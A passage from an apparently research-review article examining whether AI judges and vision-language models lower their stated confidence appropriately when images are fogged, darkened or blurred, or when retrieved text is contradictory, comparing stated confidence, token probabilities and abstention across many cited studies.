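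The opposing argument is that if snow makes the judge wrong much more often, a small drop in confidence is an under-reaction rather than restraint. An operator uses the confidence to decide whether to believe the score, so if it falls only a little, the operator will accept wrong scores, including high scores for marks that miss a line.

Hossain and colleagues' results fit both arguments. Suppose that on clean images the judge's mean confidence is 0.80 and 80% of its scores are right. In severe snow its confidence would fall to about 0.65. If 65% of its scores are still right, its confidence fell by the right amount. If only 50% are right, it fell half as far as it should have. Snow might also ruin the marks so obviously that the judge gets 85% of its scores right, in which case its confidence should have risen. The results are compatible with all three cases.

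Comparing the judge's confidence with its score also can't show whether the confidence falls too little. Useless marks on a clear photograph should get a low score with high confidence, so a confidence that moves less than the score doesn't by itself mean the judge is under-reacting. Testing for that would require comparing confidence with accuracy.

GPT-4o was badly overconfident on the JudgeBench pairs, even though it had the full text. This is some circumstantial evidence that a judge lowers its confidence too little when images are degraded. But comparing two written answers is a very different task from checking lines on a photograph, and a judge can be overconfident in all conditions and still lower its confidence by the right amount when they get worse.

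### Could they have checked the scores?

Hossain and colleagues designed the watchdog for places where no correct answer exists, so they chose to study repeatability and sensitivity instead of accuracy. But their own test photographs do have correct answers, because *TTPLA* (Abdelfattah, Wang and Wang, 2020) released them with hand-drawn labels for 8,987 towers and power lines. Rabab Abdelfattah is an author of both papers. The corruptions don't move any pixels, so the labels for a clean photograph also fit its foggy version.

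With those labels, the researchers could have computed the intersection over union (IoU) of every set of marks, which is the area that the marks and the true lines share, divided by the area that either covers. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Comparing IoU with the judge's score would have shown whether low scores went to bad marks and whether the errors became more common in snow.

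Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of check on a different task, in which a model marks the object in a video that a phrase describes. They damaged correct masks in known ways, by cutting holes in them, making them too large or too small, or adding or substituting the wrong object. Each model then estimated a mask's IoU with the correct one, without seeing the correct one. Gemini 3 Flash had a root-mean-square error of about 0.33, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Two smaller models accepted most of the masks, good or bad, and Ming-Flash-Omni rejected most of the perfect ones.

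Zhou and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that GPT-4o's scores were right even on clean photographs, although they did not test GPT-4o, degrade the videos or ask for a confidence. The results also show that scores can be consistent without being accurate, since a model that accepts everything would give very consistent scores.

IoU is an imperfect standard for power lines, which take up only 1.68% of the pixels in TTPLA, according to *PLGAN*. A mark just beside a thin line may have an IoU close to 0, although an inspector would accept it. The researchers would also have needed a rule for converting IoU into a score from 1 to 5. They could have avoided both problems by asking a few inspectors to score a sample of the overlays.

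Because the picture and the marks degrade together, a lower score in snow has three possible causes. The U-Net's marks may be worse, which justifies the lower score. The lines may be harder to see, which makes the score less certain and should lower GPT-4o's stated confidence. Or GPT-4o may give a lower score to any photograph that looks bad, even if the U-Net has found every line.

Two master's theses from the University of Southern Mississippi, both from May 2026, take the same approach. Hossain (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Power Line Perception from Aerial Imagery*, repeats the finding that the judge lowers its confidence "appropriately" as visibility gets worse. Hasan (2026) applies the watchdog to cracks in roads, bridges and buildings, where it again gives a score, a confidence and a reason. Hasan reports that its evaluations are stable and meaningful under controlled perturbations.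 The criteria for trusting the judge are also repeatability and sensitivity, which a judge could meet even if its scores were consistently too high.

### The odd result in fog

Fog produced by far the largest drop in the judge's confidence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the judge detects poor conditions.

The mildest of the three fog levels already lowered the score by 3.12 points out of a possible 4, and thicker fog made almost no difference. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this saturation. The experiment therefore included no light fog, where we might have seen the confidence begin to fall.

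On average, foggy overlays got very low scores and very low confidence. No score can exceed 5, so a drop of 3.14 means the average score in fog was at most 1.86. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a drop of 0.741 means the average confidence in fog was at most 0.26.

GPT-4o gave the same score in all five runs for 91% of the foggy images, yet its average stated confidence was barely above 0.20, the chance of guessing one of five scores at random. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the scores agreed because a bare overlay is an easy case that plainly deserves a low score. If that were so, the judge should have been confident in the score it gave.

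The judge's confidence of 0.26 may have been about right. An overlay with no marks is bad only if the photograph contains power lines, and in thick fog the judge may have been unable to see whether it did. In that case, the low score was more of a default than an easy judgment.

Another possibility is that GPT-4o took "confidence" to mean how reliable the U-Net's marks are. Its confidence would then be a second rating of their quality, and we would expect it to be low whenever the score is low. The averages are consistent with this, since ranking the fifteen conditions by score drop gives the same order as ranking them by confidence drop, apart from ties and one condition, sun flare at level 2. But the orders could also match because poor visibility lowers the score and the confidence separately, so the match doesn't prove that GPT-4o misread the question.

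Telling these explanations apart would require looking at how the judge rates bad marks on clear photographs. A judge that is reporting confidence in its verdict should give them a low score and a high confidence, while one that is rating the marks twice should give them a low value for both. The published averages combine good and bad marks, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. This matters to an operator because a confidence that only repeats the score adds no information.

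### Does more severe weather lower confidence further?

The judge's stated confidence fell further as rain and snow became more severe. From the mildest to the most severe level, the drop in confidence grew from 0.052 to 0.109 in rain and from 0.101 to 0.147 in snow. The drops in score grew as well. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a judge's stated confidence depends on how severe the degradation is, and not only on whether it is present.

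The drops in score and confidence did not always grow with corruption severity. With shadow, both became smaller at each higher level, and with sun flare they were largest at level 2. The paper's conclusion nevertheless states that the drops "increase monotonically with corruption severity", without naming exceptions. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the exceptions earlier in the paper, where they suggest that extra glare may hide some of the clutter in a picture.

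They had planned to measure the trend with a Spearman rank correlation between the severity level and the average score drop. The correlation is 1 when the drop grows at every step and −1 when it shrinks at every step. From their figures, it is 1 for rain and snow, 0.5 for sun flare, −0.5 for fog and −1 for shadow, and the values for confidence are identical. Even a 1 is weak evidence here, because three levels in random order produce it one time in six. The non-overlapping confidence intervals for mild and severe rain are more convincing.

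The reversal with shadow may be chance, since the intervals for its three levels overlap widely. The level numbers also may not correspond to how much of the power lines a shadow hides, in which case the judge could be responding correctly to the images even though its responses don't follow the severity scale. Either way, the evidence for a graded response comes from two of the five corruptions.

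### What a score from 1 to 5 leaves out

The judge may also have reacted to the weather in ways its steady scores don't show. The printed score is usually just the one the model gives the highest probability. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, describe two judges that both print a 4. One puts nearly all its probability on 4, while the other is much less sure and spreads it over 3, 4 and 5. A yes-or-no verdict leaves out even more of this information, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls it a one-bit degradation of the probabilities behind it.

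Suppose that on a clean photograph a judge gives a probability of 0.55 to a score of 5, 0.40 to a 4 and 0.05 to a 3. In light snow these become 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The most likely score is 5 both times. The expected score, which weights each score by its probability, falls from 4.50 to 4.25, and the probability of the top score falls by 10 percentage points. An experiment that records only the printed score would show no effect from the snow.

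Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared most likely scores with expected scores on pairs of answers where people had agreed on the better one. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On the benchmark RewardBench, GPT-4o rated each answer separately from 1 to 9 without first giving an explanation. Its accuracy was 84.0% with the most likely scores and 88.0% with the expected scores. Much of the difference came from the 17% of pairs where the most likely scores were tied. In those pairs, the better answer had the higher expected score 72% of the time.

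In the same study, asking for an explanation before the score also made the probabilities more concentrated. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that explains its reasoning first may therefore show little uncertainty in its score probabilities.

A finer scoring scale doesn't reliably help. When Wang, Zhang and Choi changed the scale from 1–9 to 1–99, the accuracy of GPT-4o's most likely score fell to 81.7%. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that judges agree best with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each worked best for at least one combination of model and dataset. A five-point scale is therefore a reasonable choice for drone images, provided someone also records the probabilities.

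*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines a 100-point scale with expected scores to reduce contradictions between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons. In these contradictions, the judge scores one answer higher but, when comparing the two directly, prefers the other or rates them equal. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, contradictions fell from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Some of that improvement is almost automatic, because equal scores also count as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and expected scores are rarely equal.

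They also prove that two sets of probabilities with different amounts of uncertainty can have the same discrete score but different expected scores. The expected score doesn't distinguish every such pair, however. It is 3 for a judge that is certain of a 3, and also for a judge that gives equal probability to 1 and 5. Measuring how sure the judge is therefore requires the spread of the probabilities as well as the expected score.

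Hossain and colleagues could have recorded both the judge's stated confidence and its token probabilities, because GPT-4o returns enough token probabilities to cover five scores. These records would have shown whether light rain lowered the probability of a score even when the score itself didn't change, and whether stated confidence fell too. If a newer model doesn't return token probabilities, an operator may have to use stated confidence instead.

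## Does confidence follow accuracy when models answer questions about degraded images?

The drone experiment could not show whether GPT-4o's confidence fell far enough in fog, because nobody measured how often its scores were right. Visual question answering experiments can, because the correct answers are known. Researchers degrade photographs in steps, ask a model questions about them, and compare its average confidence with its accuracy at each step. In most of these experiments, models' stated confidence falls far less than their accuracy, and sometimes it doesn't fall at all. It falls much more in some models released in 2026.

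A model that answers questions about an image has to find something in it, while a judge has to decide whether someone else's work is good. A judge may tend to accept whatever it receives, or default to a low score when it can see very little, and question-answering experiments rarely test for these habits. They do test whether a model notices when a photograph is too degraded to support an answer, which a judge that inspects photographs also needs to do.

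### Commercial models on noisy and blurred photographs

An early study, *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025), tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on 36 easy questions about photographs, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks. Each photograph had a clean version and 15 corrupted ones, with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five levels of severity. The researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

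On the easy and hard questions, the models stated a confidence from 0 to 100%. On the easy questions, every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy at every level of every corruption. Accuracy slipped as the corruption got worse, while confidence stayed fairly level, so the gap widened, most clearly under noise. The gap also widened on the hard questions, under all three corruptions. For example, GPT-4 Vision correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After some noise was added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

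Confidence sometimes fell as images were degraded. For example, as blur increased, Claude 3 Opus went from naming a bridge in Kyoto to guessing Lake Como in Italy, and its confidence declined but never dropped below 60%.

When images were severely degraded, the models sometimes refused to answer. Borszukovszki and colleagues counted a refusal as neither right nor wrong and recorded no confidence for it. GPT-4 Vision refused far more of the hard questions than of the easy ones, and it also had the lowest calibration error of the three models. The researchers conclude that refusing can improve calibration.

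Part of that improvement comes from leaving refusals out of the scoring. Suppose a model states 0.9 for each of 30 images and gets 18 right, so its accuracy is 0.60 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30. If it refuses ten of the images it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the other 20 is 0.90 and the gap disappears, although it still states 0.9 every time. Refusals are useful warnings to an operator, but leaving them out means the confidence averages omit the cases where the models showed the most doubt.

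The models also recognized some kinds of damage better than others. They were more likely to detect heavy blur and refuse to answer, but sometimes mistook noise for a pointillist painting, which is made of small colored dots.

In the counting tasks, the models had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it. The share was about as low for clean images, so corrupting the images could not lower it much further.

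### Stated confidence and token probabilities in the dark

The companies behind those three models did not provide token probabilities, but with open models, researchers can compare these probabilities with stated confidence. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, each with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each of 100 photographs, both models had to choose the name of the food from four options.

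The degradations imitated faults in phone photos: compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and reduced resolution. Each had three levels, so with the clean photos there were 19 conditions per model and 3,800 predictions in all. Token-probability confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

Qwen2-VL's accuracy was at least 0.87 in every condition except severe low light, where the photographs had 15% of their original brightness and added noise. In that condition, accuracy dropped from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but the model's stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its token-probability confidence by only 0.057.

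Dividing the fall in confidence by the fall in accuracy gives a response ratio, which is 1 for a model calibrated on both clean and degraded images. For Qwen2-VL, the ratio was 0.04 for stated confidence and 0.07 for token probabilities. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42 and its token-probability confidence fell from 0.935 to 0.838, a ratio of 0.18. In a pilot with three different prompts, only one of SmolVLM's 15 replies stated a confidence.

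Ferdous argues that token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones well. On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL's error-detection AUROC was 0.92 for token probabilities and 0.49 for stated confidence. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Qwen2-VL got 99 of 100 questions right, so each AUROC depends on a single error. Ferdous describes the difference as statistically robust in four conditions, but Qwen2-VL made only one error in each.

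Conditions with more errors are more informative, and they point the same way:

| Condition | Errors | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probabilities lost their advantage in severe low light, where the model made most of its errors. They would have helped an operator catch errors only in less degraded photographs.

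Temperature scaling made calibration worse in severe low light. Ferdous fitted it on clean photographs, where Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was about 0.90 but its accuracy was 0.99, so the correction had to raise confidence. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, which turns 0.90 into 0.99, and the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean photographs fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same correction raised stated confidence from 0.87 to 0.98 while accuracy stayed at 0.22, so the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756. Ovadia and colleagues had already seen temperature scaling fail on strongly corrupted images, but this case is more extreme because the correction raised confidence that was already too high.

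The accuracy of 0.22 may be too low. In a follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), the same model had an accuracy of 0.60 in severe low light on food photographs chosen and darkened in the same way. The follow-up accepts a food name alone as an answer, even if the model ignores the requested format. The first experiment may have marked such replies wrong, but Ferdous does not explain why the two results differ. If 0.60 is closer to the true accuracy, the model was not just guessing, but its accuracy still fell by about 0.4, more than ten times as much as its stated confidence.

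### Fog measured in meters

A level called "severe" in one experiment may be mild in another. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, avoided this problem by making fog of a known visibility, V, in meters. They blended each point of a photograph with the brightness of the fog, according to its distance z from the camera:

observed = t × scene + (1 − t) × fog, where t = e^(−3.912 z / V)

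The researchers lowered visibility from 250 meters to 1.95 across eight levels, halving it each time. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which only 2% of a scene's light gets through. For an object 13.8 meters away, the typical depth of their scenes, 42% of the light gets through when visibility is 62.5 meters, 3% at 15.6 meters and 0.1% at 7.8 meters. In a second series, they simulated clear ocean water.

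The study tested five open models with two to five billion parameters on up to 1,000 everyday photographs. A red box marked one object in each photograph, and the model had to choose the object's name from four options. The box was drawn after the fog was added so that the box stayed visible. Token-probability confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. The model then stated its confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply.

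Accuracy stayed close to its clean value down to about 60 meters and then fell quickly to chance. To describe how far confidence lags behind, Fauzan and Surya define a blind-spot width:

W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware)

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clean value to chance, and V_aware is the visibility at which confidence has fallen halfway. W is 0 if the two are equal and positive if confidence reaches its halfway point only in thicker fog. A W of 1 means that V_aware is a tenth of V_acc.

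For example, Qwen3-VL-2B has an accuracy of 0.99 on clean images, and chance is 0.25, so the halfway point is 0.62. Accuracy is 0.74 at 15.6 meters and 0.38 at 7.8 meters, and interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives a V_acc of 12.4 meters. Token-probability confidence starts at 1.00, so its halfway point is also about 0.62, but it is still 0.81 in the thickest fog. V_aware is therefore below 1.95 meters, and W is at least log₁₀(12.4 / 1.95) = 0.80. This means that visibility fell by a factor of more than six after the model had lost half of its above-chance accuracy, and its confidence had still not fallen halfway.

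The table compares clean images with the thickest fog.

| Model | Accuracy | Token-probability confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.99 → 0.25 | 1.00 → 0.81 | 0.95 → 0.90 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.98 → 0.24 | 0.98 → 0.68 | 0.90 → 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.96 → 0.29 | 1.00 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.99 → 0.31 | 1.00 → 0.84 | 0.95 → 0.61 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.85 → 0.25 | 0.70 → 0.38 | – |

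Stated confidence barely changed for three of the four models that reported it, and InternVL's rose slightly. Token probabilities changed more, but for every model they fell by at most slightly more than half as much as accuracy.

As with the food photographs, token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones only while something was still visible. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC was 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 meters, 0.89 at 15.6 meters and 0.53 at 1.95 meters. Setting a high cut-off doesn't solve this, because across the fog and water images with a visibility of 15.6 meters or less, only 45% of the answers to which Qwen3-VL-2B gave a probability of at least 0.9 were right.

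#### Is there anything left to see?

Fauzan and Surya replaced the photograph with a plain grey image that contained only the red box, to check whether some trace of the object had survived in the thickest fog and justified part of the confidence. With no evidence of the object, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy was 0.26, its token-probability confidence was 0.82 and its stated confidence was 0.90, almost exactly as in thick fog. The other models' confidences were also close to their values in fog.

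*MIRAGE* (2026) tested frontier models on questions about images that were left out entirely. The models described the missing images and answered without any sign of doubt, at rates that reached 90 to 100% for most of them.

#### Asking in other words

To check whether the wording of the confidence request was at fault, Fauzan and Surya tried three versions with Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL on 300 photographs. The standard version asked how confident the model was that its answer was correct. The second asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The third told the model, "if the image is too unclear to be sure, give a low number".

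In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 0.90, 0.73 and 0.96 under the three versions, while its accuracy was 0.22. InternVL's averaged 0.94, 0.99 and 0.90, with an accuracy of 0.26. The explicit instruction to give low numbers had almost no effect on either model.

They conclude that wording changes the level of confidence but never makes it follow accuracy. That is slightly too strong for Qwen3-VL-2B with the second version of the wording. Its confidence fell steadily from 0.99 to 0.73 as the fog thickened. This drop was about a third as large as the drop in accuracy, compared with less than a tenth for the standard request. It was still far too small, and the same wording raised InternVL's confidence.

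#### Two exceptions

SmolVLM2's token-probability confidence reached its halfway point at nearly the same visibility as its accuracy, giving a W of 0.07. W measures when confidence falls, not whether its level is right. The model was still underconfident on clean images, with a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.85, and overconfident in thick fog, with a confidence of 0.38 and an accuracy of 0.25.

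Qwen3-VL-4B was the only model whose stated confidence fell substantially on this task, from 0.95 to 0.61. Its response ratio was 0.5, yet its W was at least 0.79, nearly the same as for models whose stated confidence hardly moved. This is because its confidence stayed 0.01 above its halfway point of 0.60. Under water, its confidence fell to 0.59, just below that point. A lower bound on W should therefore be read together with the confidence values.

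### Letting the model decline

Letting the same models decline to answer gave a much better warning that an image was degraded. In a separate prompt, Fauzan and Surya added a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At a visibility of 7.8 meters, Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for 85% of questions, and InternVL, Gemma and Qwen3-VL-4B chose it for 92 to 97%. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B chose it 93% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 0.90 on the same images when it had to answer.

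For these four models, abstention reached its halfway point in slightly thinner fog than accuracy did, with W between −0.21 and −0.06. Declining this early loses some correct answers. At 15.6 meters, Qwen3-VL-4B was right on 74% of questions when it had to answer and declined 64% when it could. These shares add up to 138%, so it declined at least 38% of all the questions despite answering them correctly when it had to.

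The wording of the fifth option mattered for some models. At 7.8 meters, Qwen3-VL-2B chose the longer wording for 85% of questions but "I don't know" for only 53%. Under water, it chose "I don't know" for no more than 30% of questions at any visibility. Gemma chose the two wordings about equally often. SmolVLM2 chose the longer wording for 96% of clear photographs, so its choice of that option is useless as a warning that an image is degraded.

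Abstention failed almost completely when the question had a yes-or-no answer. Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a bus, using the right name in half of the questions and a wrong one in the rest. As the fog thickened, the models began to answer "no" to nearly everything, so their accuracy fell to 50%. Even with the longer option available, the four models that had earlier used it well declined to answer at most 10% of questions at 7.8 meters. Their token-probability confidence was between 0.92 and 1.00 in the thickest fog.

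Fauzan and Surya think this question measures whether the model believes the object is visible. A model that sees only fog may take "no" to mean that it can't see a bus, and it could reasonably be sure of that. Similarly, if a pass-or-fail judge can't tell whether the work is correct and fails it by default, its confidence could remain high and it might not use an option to decline.

When the images were foggy, InternVL's stated confidence on yes-or-no questions fell from 0.94 to 0.40 and its accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.50, so the two dropped by similar amounts. But when it had to choose among four names in the same fog, its stated confidence rose. A model whose confidence follows its accuracy on one type of question may therefore not do the same on another.

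Larger models also decline to answer more often when the prompt mentions declining. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of items, each a simulated physics video with a question. One item in each pair can be answered. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself has no answer. When the prompt did not mention declining, GPT-5 Pro declined 18% of the unanswerable items and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 30%. When the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5 Pro declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 83%, and they wrongly declined only 2% and 4% of the answerable items, respectively.

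Those averages include questions that are themselves faulty, which are usually easier for models to spot than missing evidence. When a wall hid the outcome and the prompt did not mention declining, GPT-5 Pro declined to answer 24% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11%.

### When corruption makes a wrong answer right

Accuracy doesn't always fall when an image gets worse. SmolVLM2 was right 85% of the time on clean photographs and 88% in the lightest fog. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, warn that such gains can be misleading. Their benchmark, Bench-C, has 849 multiple-choice questions about images, which it corrupts in 19 ways at five levels of severity. They tested 13 open models and recorded the probability each model gave to every option, but did not ask the models to state their confidence.

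Sui and colleagues say that mild corruption can raise a model's accuracy, by correcting more answers than it spoils, while making the probabilities behind the answers less reliable. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 clean images, and mild blur changes eight of its answers, turning five wrong ones right and three right ones wrong. Accuracy rises to 62%, but the model has not become better at seeing through blur. It may have lost support for many of the answers it kept, and it may be very confident in its three new errors.

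Such gains are the exception in their results. Averaged over all corruptions and levels, accuracy fell for each of the 13 models, by 4.0 to 11.5 percentage points. Corruption turned 12.0% of answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues picked questions on which three small models often changed their answers when the image got worse.

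Their results also give a lower bound on the models' average confidence in the new errors. For each answer, they measure the distance between the model's confidence and the ideal value, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When a model goes from right with confidence p to wrong with confidence q, this distance changes from 1 − p to q, a rise of p + q − 1. The average rise was 0.679. Since p can't be more than 1, the average confidence in the new errors was at least 0.679.

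When an answer stayed right, its confidence fell by an average of only 0.019. Sui and colleagues treat this drop as hidden damage, and it lowers their summary score, the Robustness Alignment Score. But an ideal observer would also be less sure of a right answer when the image is blurred. A low score can therefore partly reflect appropriate doubt, and doesn't by itself show that a model under-reacts to degradation.

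The score also adds little to the accuracy figures, because ranking the 13 models by score gives almost the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy they lost. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, had the worst score and the largest loss of accuracy, although it was still the most accurate model on corrupted images.

### Do larger and newer models react more?

Most of the models in these experiments are small, so larger ones might react more strongly. *Bigger or Cheaper?* tested this by comparing versions of Qwen2-VL with two and seven billion parameters, both compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Averaged over the clean and degraded food photographs, the AUROC of token probabilities rose from 0.80 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger, while that of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. In low light, the AUROC of the larger model's stated confidence was still close to chance at every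 level, between 0.51 and 0.56.

Ferdous concludes that a larger model has a much better internal signal of its errors but is hardly better at stating it. However, some of the improvement in the token-probability signal may come from compression, which badly damaged the smaller model's signal. Without compression, the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.95, only 0.03 below that of the larger compressed model.

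The larger model's token probabilities fell when the photographs were dark. Ferdous set a probability cut-off at which the model would answer 90% of the clean photographs, then applied it to the dark ones. In severe low light the model answered only 39%, all correctly. The smaller compressed model answered 48% and got about one in eight of those wrong. The larger model's 39 correct answers are encouraging but don't prove that the cut-off is safe, because a true error rate of up to about 7% could plausibly produce the same result.

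In fog, greater model size seemed to help stated confidence. The stated confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B fell seven times as far as that of Qwen3-VL-2B, but its token-probability confidence fell slightly less. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, which concerns how well confidence ranks answers rather than how far its average falls. The two comparisons also use different model families, and Fauzan and Surya don't treat their result as an effect of scale. Neither comparison includes a model above seven billion parameters, and companies usually use far larger models as judges.

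#### Commercial models of 2026

The most recent evidence, *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), concerns a kind of degradation that an operator may not know about. Many commercial services shrink large images before the model receives them. A car that is 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8000 by 6000 pixels is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude.

Vohra and Xu asked models 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. One option was always that the image did not show enough detail. They asked each question with the whole photograph alone and again with up to nine tiles cut from the original, which preserve more detail. If a model was right with the tiles and wrong without them, shrinking the photograph had probably removed the detail it needed. The table shows how the models replied to the whole photograph alone in those cases. Low confidence means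 below 70 out of 100.

| Model | Could not tell | Wrong, low confidence | Wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

All four models declined about half the time. When they answered, Claude usually stated a low confidence and Gemini never did. The larger model from each company did slightly better than the smaller one, but the difference between the companies was about 40 percentage points. Whatever Anthropic and Google do differently therefore seems to matter more here than model size. The comparison provides little evidence about OpenAI's models because OpenAI's service had rejected most of these photographs as too large.

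The table covers only wrong answers, so a model that was unsure about everything would do well in it. Claude was more selective. Vohra and Xu calculated the effect of sending the tiles only after Claude declined or stated a low confidence. Accuracy would be within 1.4 percentage points of always sending the tiles, using 62 to 70% of the image tokens. If Claude had been unsure every time, this approach would have used more image tokens than sending the tiles from the start.

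This is the best result so far for stated confidence on degraded images, but it doesn't show that Claude is calibrated, because the experiment didn't compare average confidence with accuracy as the images got worse. The experiment also used each model at a low reasoning setting and asked every question once. Vohra and Xu cite a larger medical benchmark, *MedQ-Deg* (2026), as evidence that models instead stay confident as image quality drops. It has 24,894 questions about medical images, with 18 kinds of degradation at three levels set by radiologists.

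A further test by Vohra and Xu shows that stated confidence is easy to misread. They asked models to read printed codes, many of them far too small to read. For 98% of these tiny codes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a confidence of 70 or more, but in each of those replies the model also reported that the code was unreadable. The high number referred to that report, so it wasn't evidence of extreme overconfidence. GPT-4o's very low confidence in the foggy drone photographs may also have referred to something other than its verdict.

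## What happens when the text is noisy, contradictory or reworded?

A text can become worse evidence without looking any different. A search may return the wrong document, two passages may contradict each other, or a transcript may contain a plausible wrong word. Contradictory passages and spelling mistakes made models' answers much less accurate but barely changed the models' confidence. Most of this evidence comes from models that answer questions, not judges. The largest test of judges' confidence reworded the text without removing anything, so it can't show whether a judge's confidence falls when evidence is missing.

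### Passages that contradict or distract

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how unhelpful passages affect stated confidence in *NOVA*, first posted that January as *NAACL*. They tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on four question-answering benchmarks. When the passages came from real Wikipedia searches, the models' average ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58.

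To find out which passages caused the problem, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three kinds of bad passages. A counterfactual passage supports a specific wrong answer, a relevant passage is on the right topic but doesn't contain the answer, and an irrelevant passage has nothing to do with the question. Each model received a good passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two bad passages of the same kind. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks and three positions of the good passage.

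| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B, ECE | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| With two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| With two relevant | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| With two counterfactual | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Counterfactual passages did by far the most harm, raising the ECE about fivefold and lowering the AUROC to chance. Yet average confidence stayed close to its level with the good passage alone. On the Natural Questions benchmark, Llama's ECE rose from 0.14 to 0.48. If Llama was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy must have fallen by at least 0.34 while its confidence barely changed.

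One example question is about the home planet of a character from *The Simpsons*. One passage names the right planet, and the other two each name a different wrong one. Llama's response noted the conflict but still gave one of the wrong planets, with a stated confidence of 80%. A reader with no reason to prefer any of the three passages would be about 33% sure.

Adding either irrelevant or relevant passages raised the models' average confidence, although the good passage was still there and an ideal reader would have ignored the additions. Liu and colleagues suggest that models mistake more text for more evidence. Their comparison can't quite establish this, because it sets one passage against three. Giving the model three passages that all support the right answer would show whether the extra length raises confidence by itself.

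Llama's confidence was much less reliable with false evidence than with missing evidence. With only irrelevant passages, Llama had to answer from memory, and its confidence gave some indication of which answers it knew. The AUROC was 0.74, higher than with the good passage alone, though the ECE was 0.27. With only counterfactual passages, the ECE was 0.78 and the AUROC 0.42, so wrong answers tended to carry higher confidence than right ones.

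*BLUFF-1000* is a benchmark that simulates poor searches with conflicting sources. Its tests of seven models similarly found early signs that the models' stated uncertainty doesn't match the quality of their sources.

#### Training models to notice

Liu and colleagues trained their four models to follow three rules. If passages contradict each other, the model should answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without any passages. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should again answer from memory.

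To produce training examples, each model answered each noisy question 16 times. The researchers kept the replies that classified the passages correctly and applied the rules. For each question, they then chose the remaining reply whose confidence was closest to 100% if its answer was right, or to 0% if its answer was wrong. This left about 1,900 examples per model.

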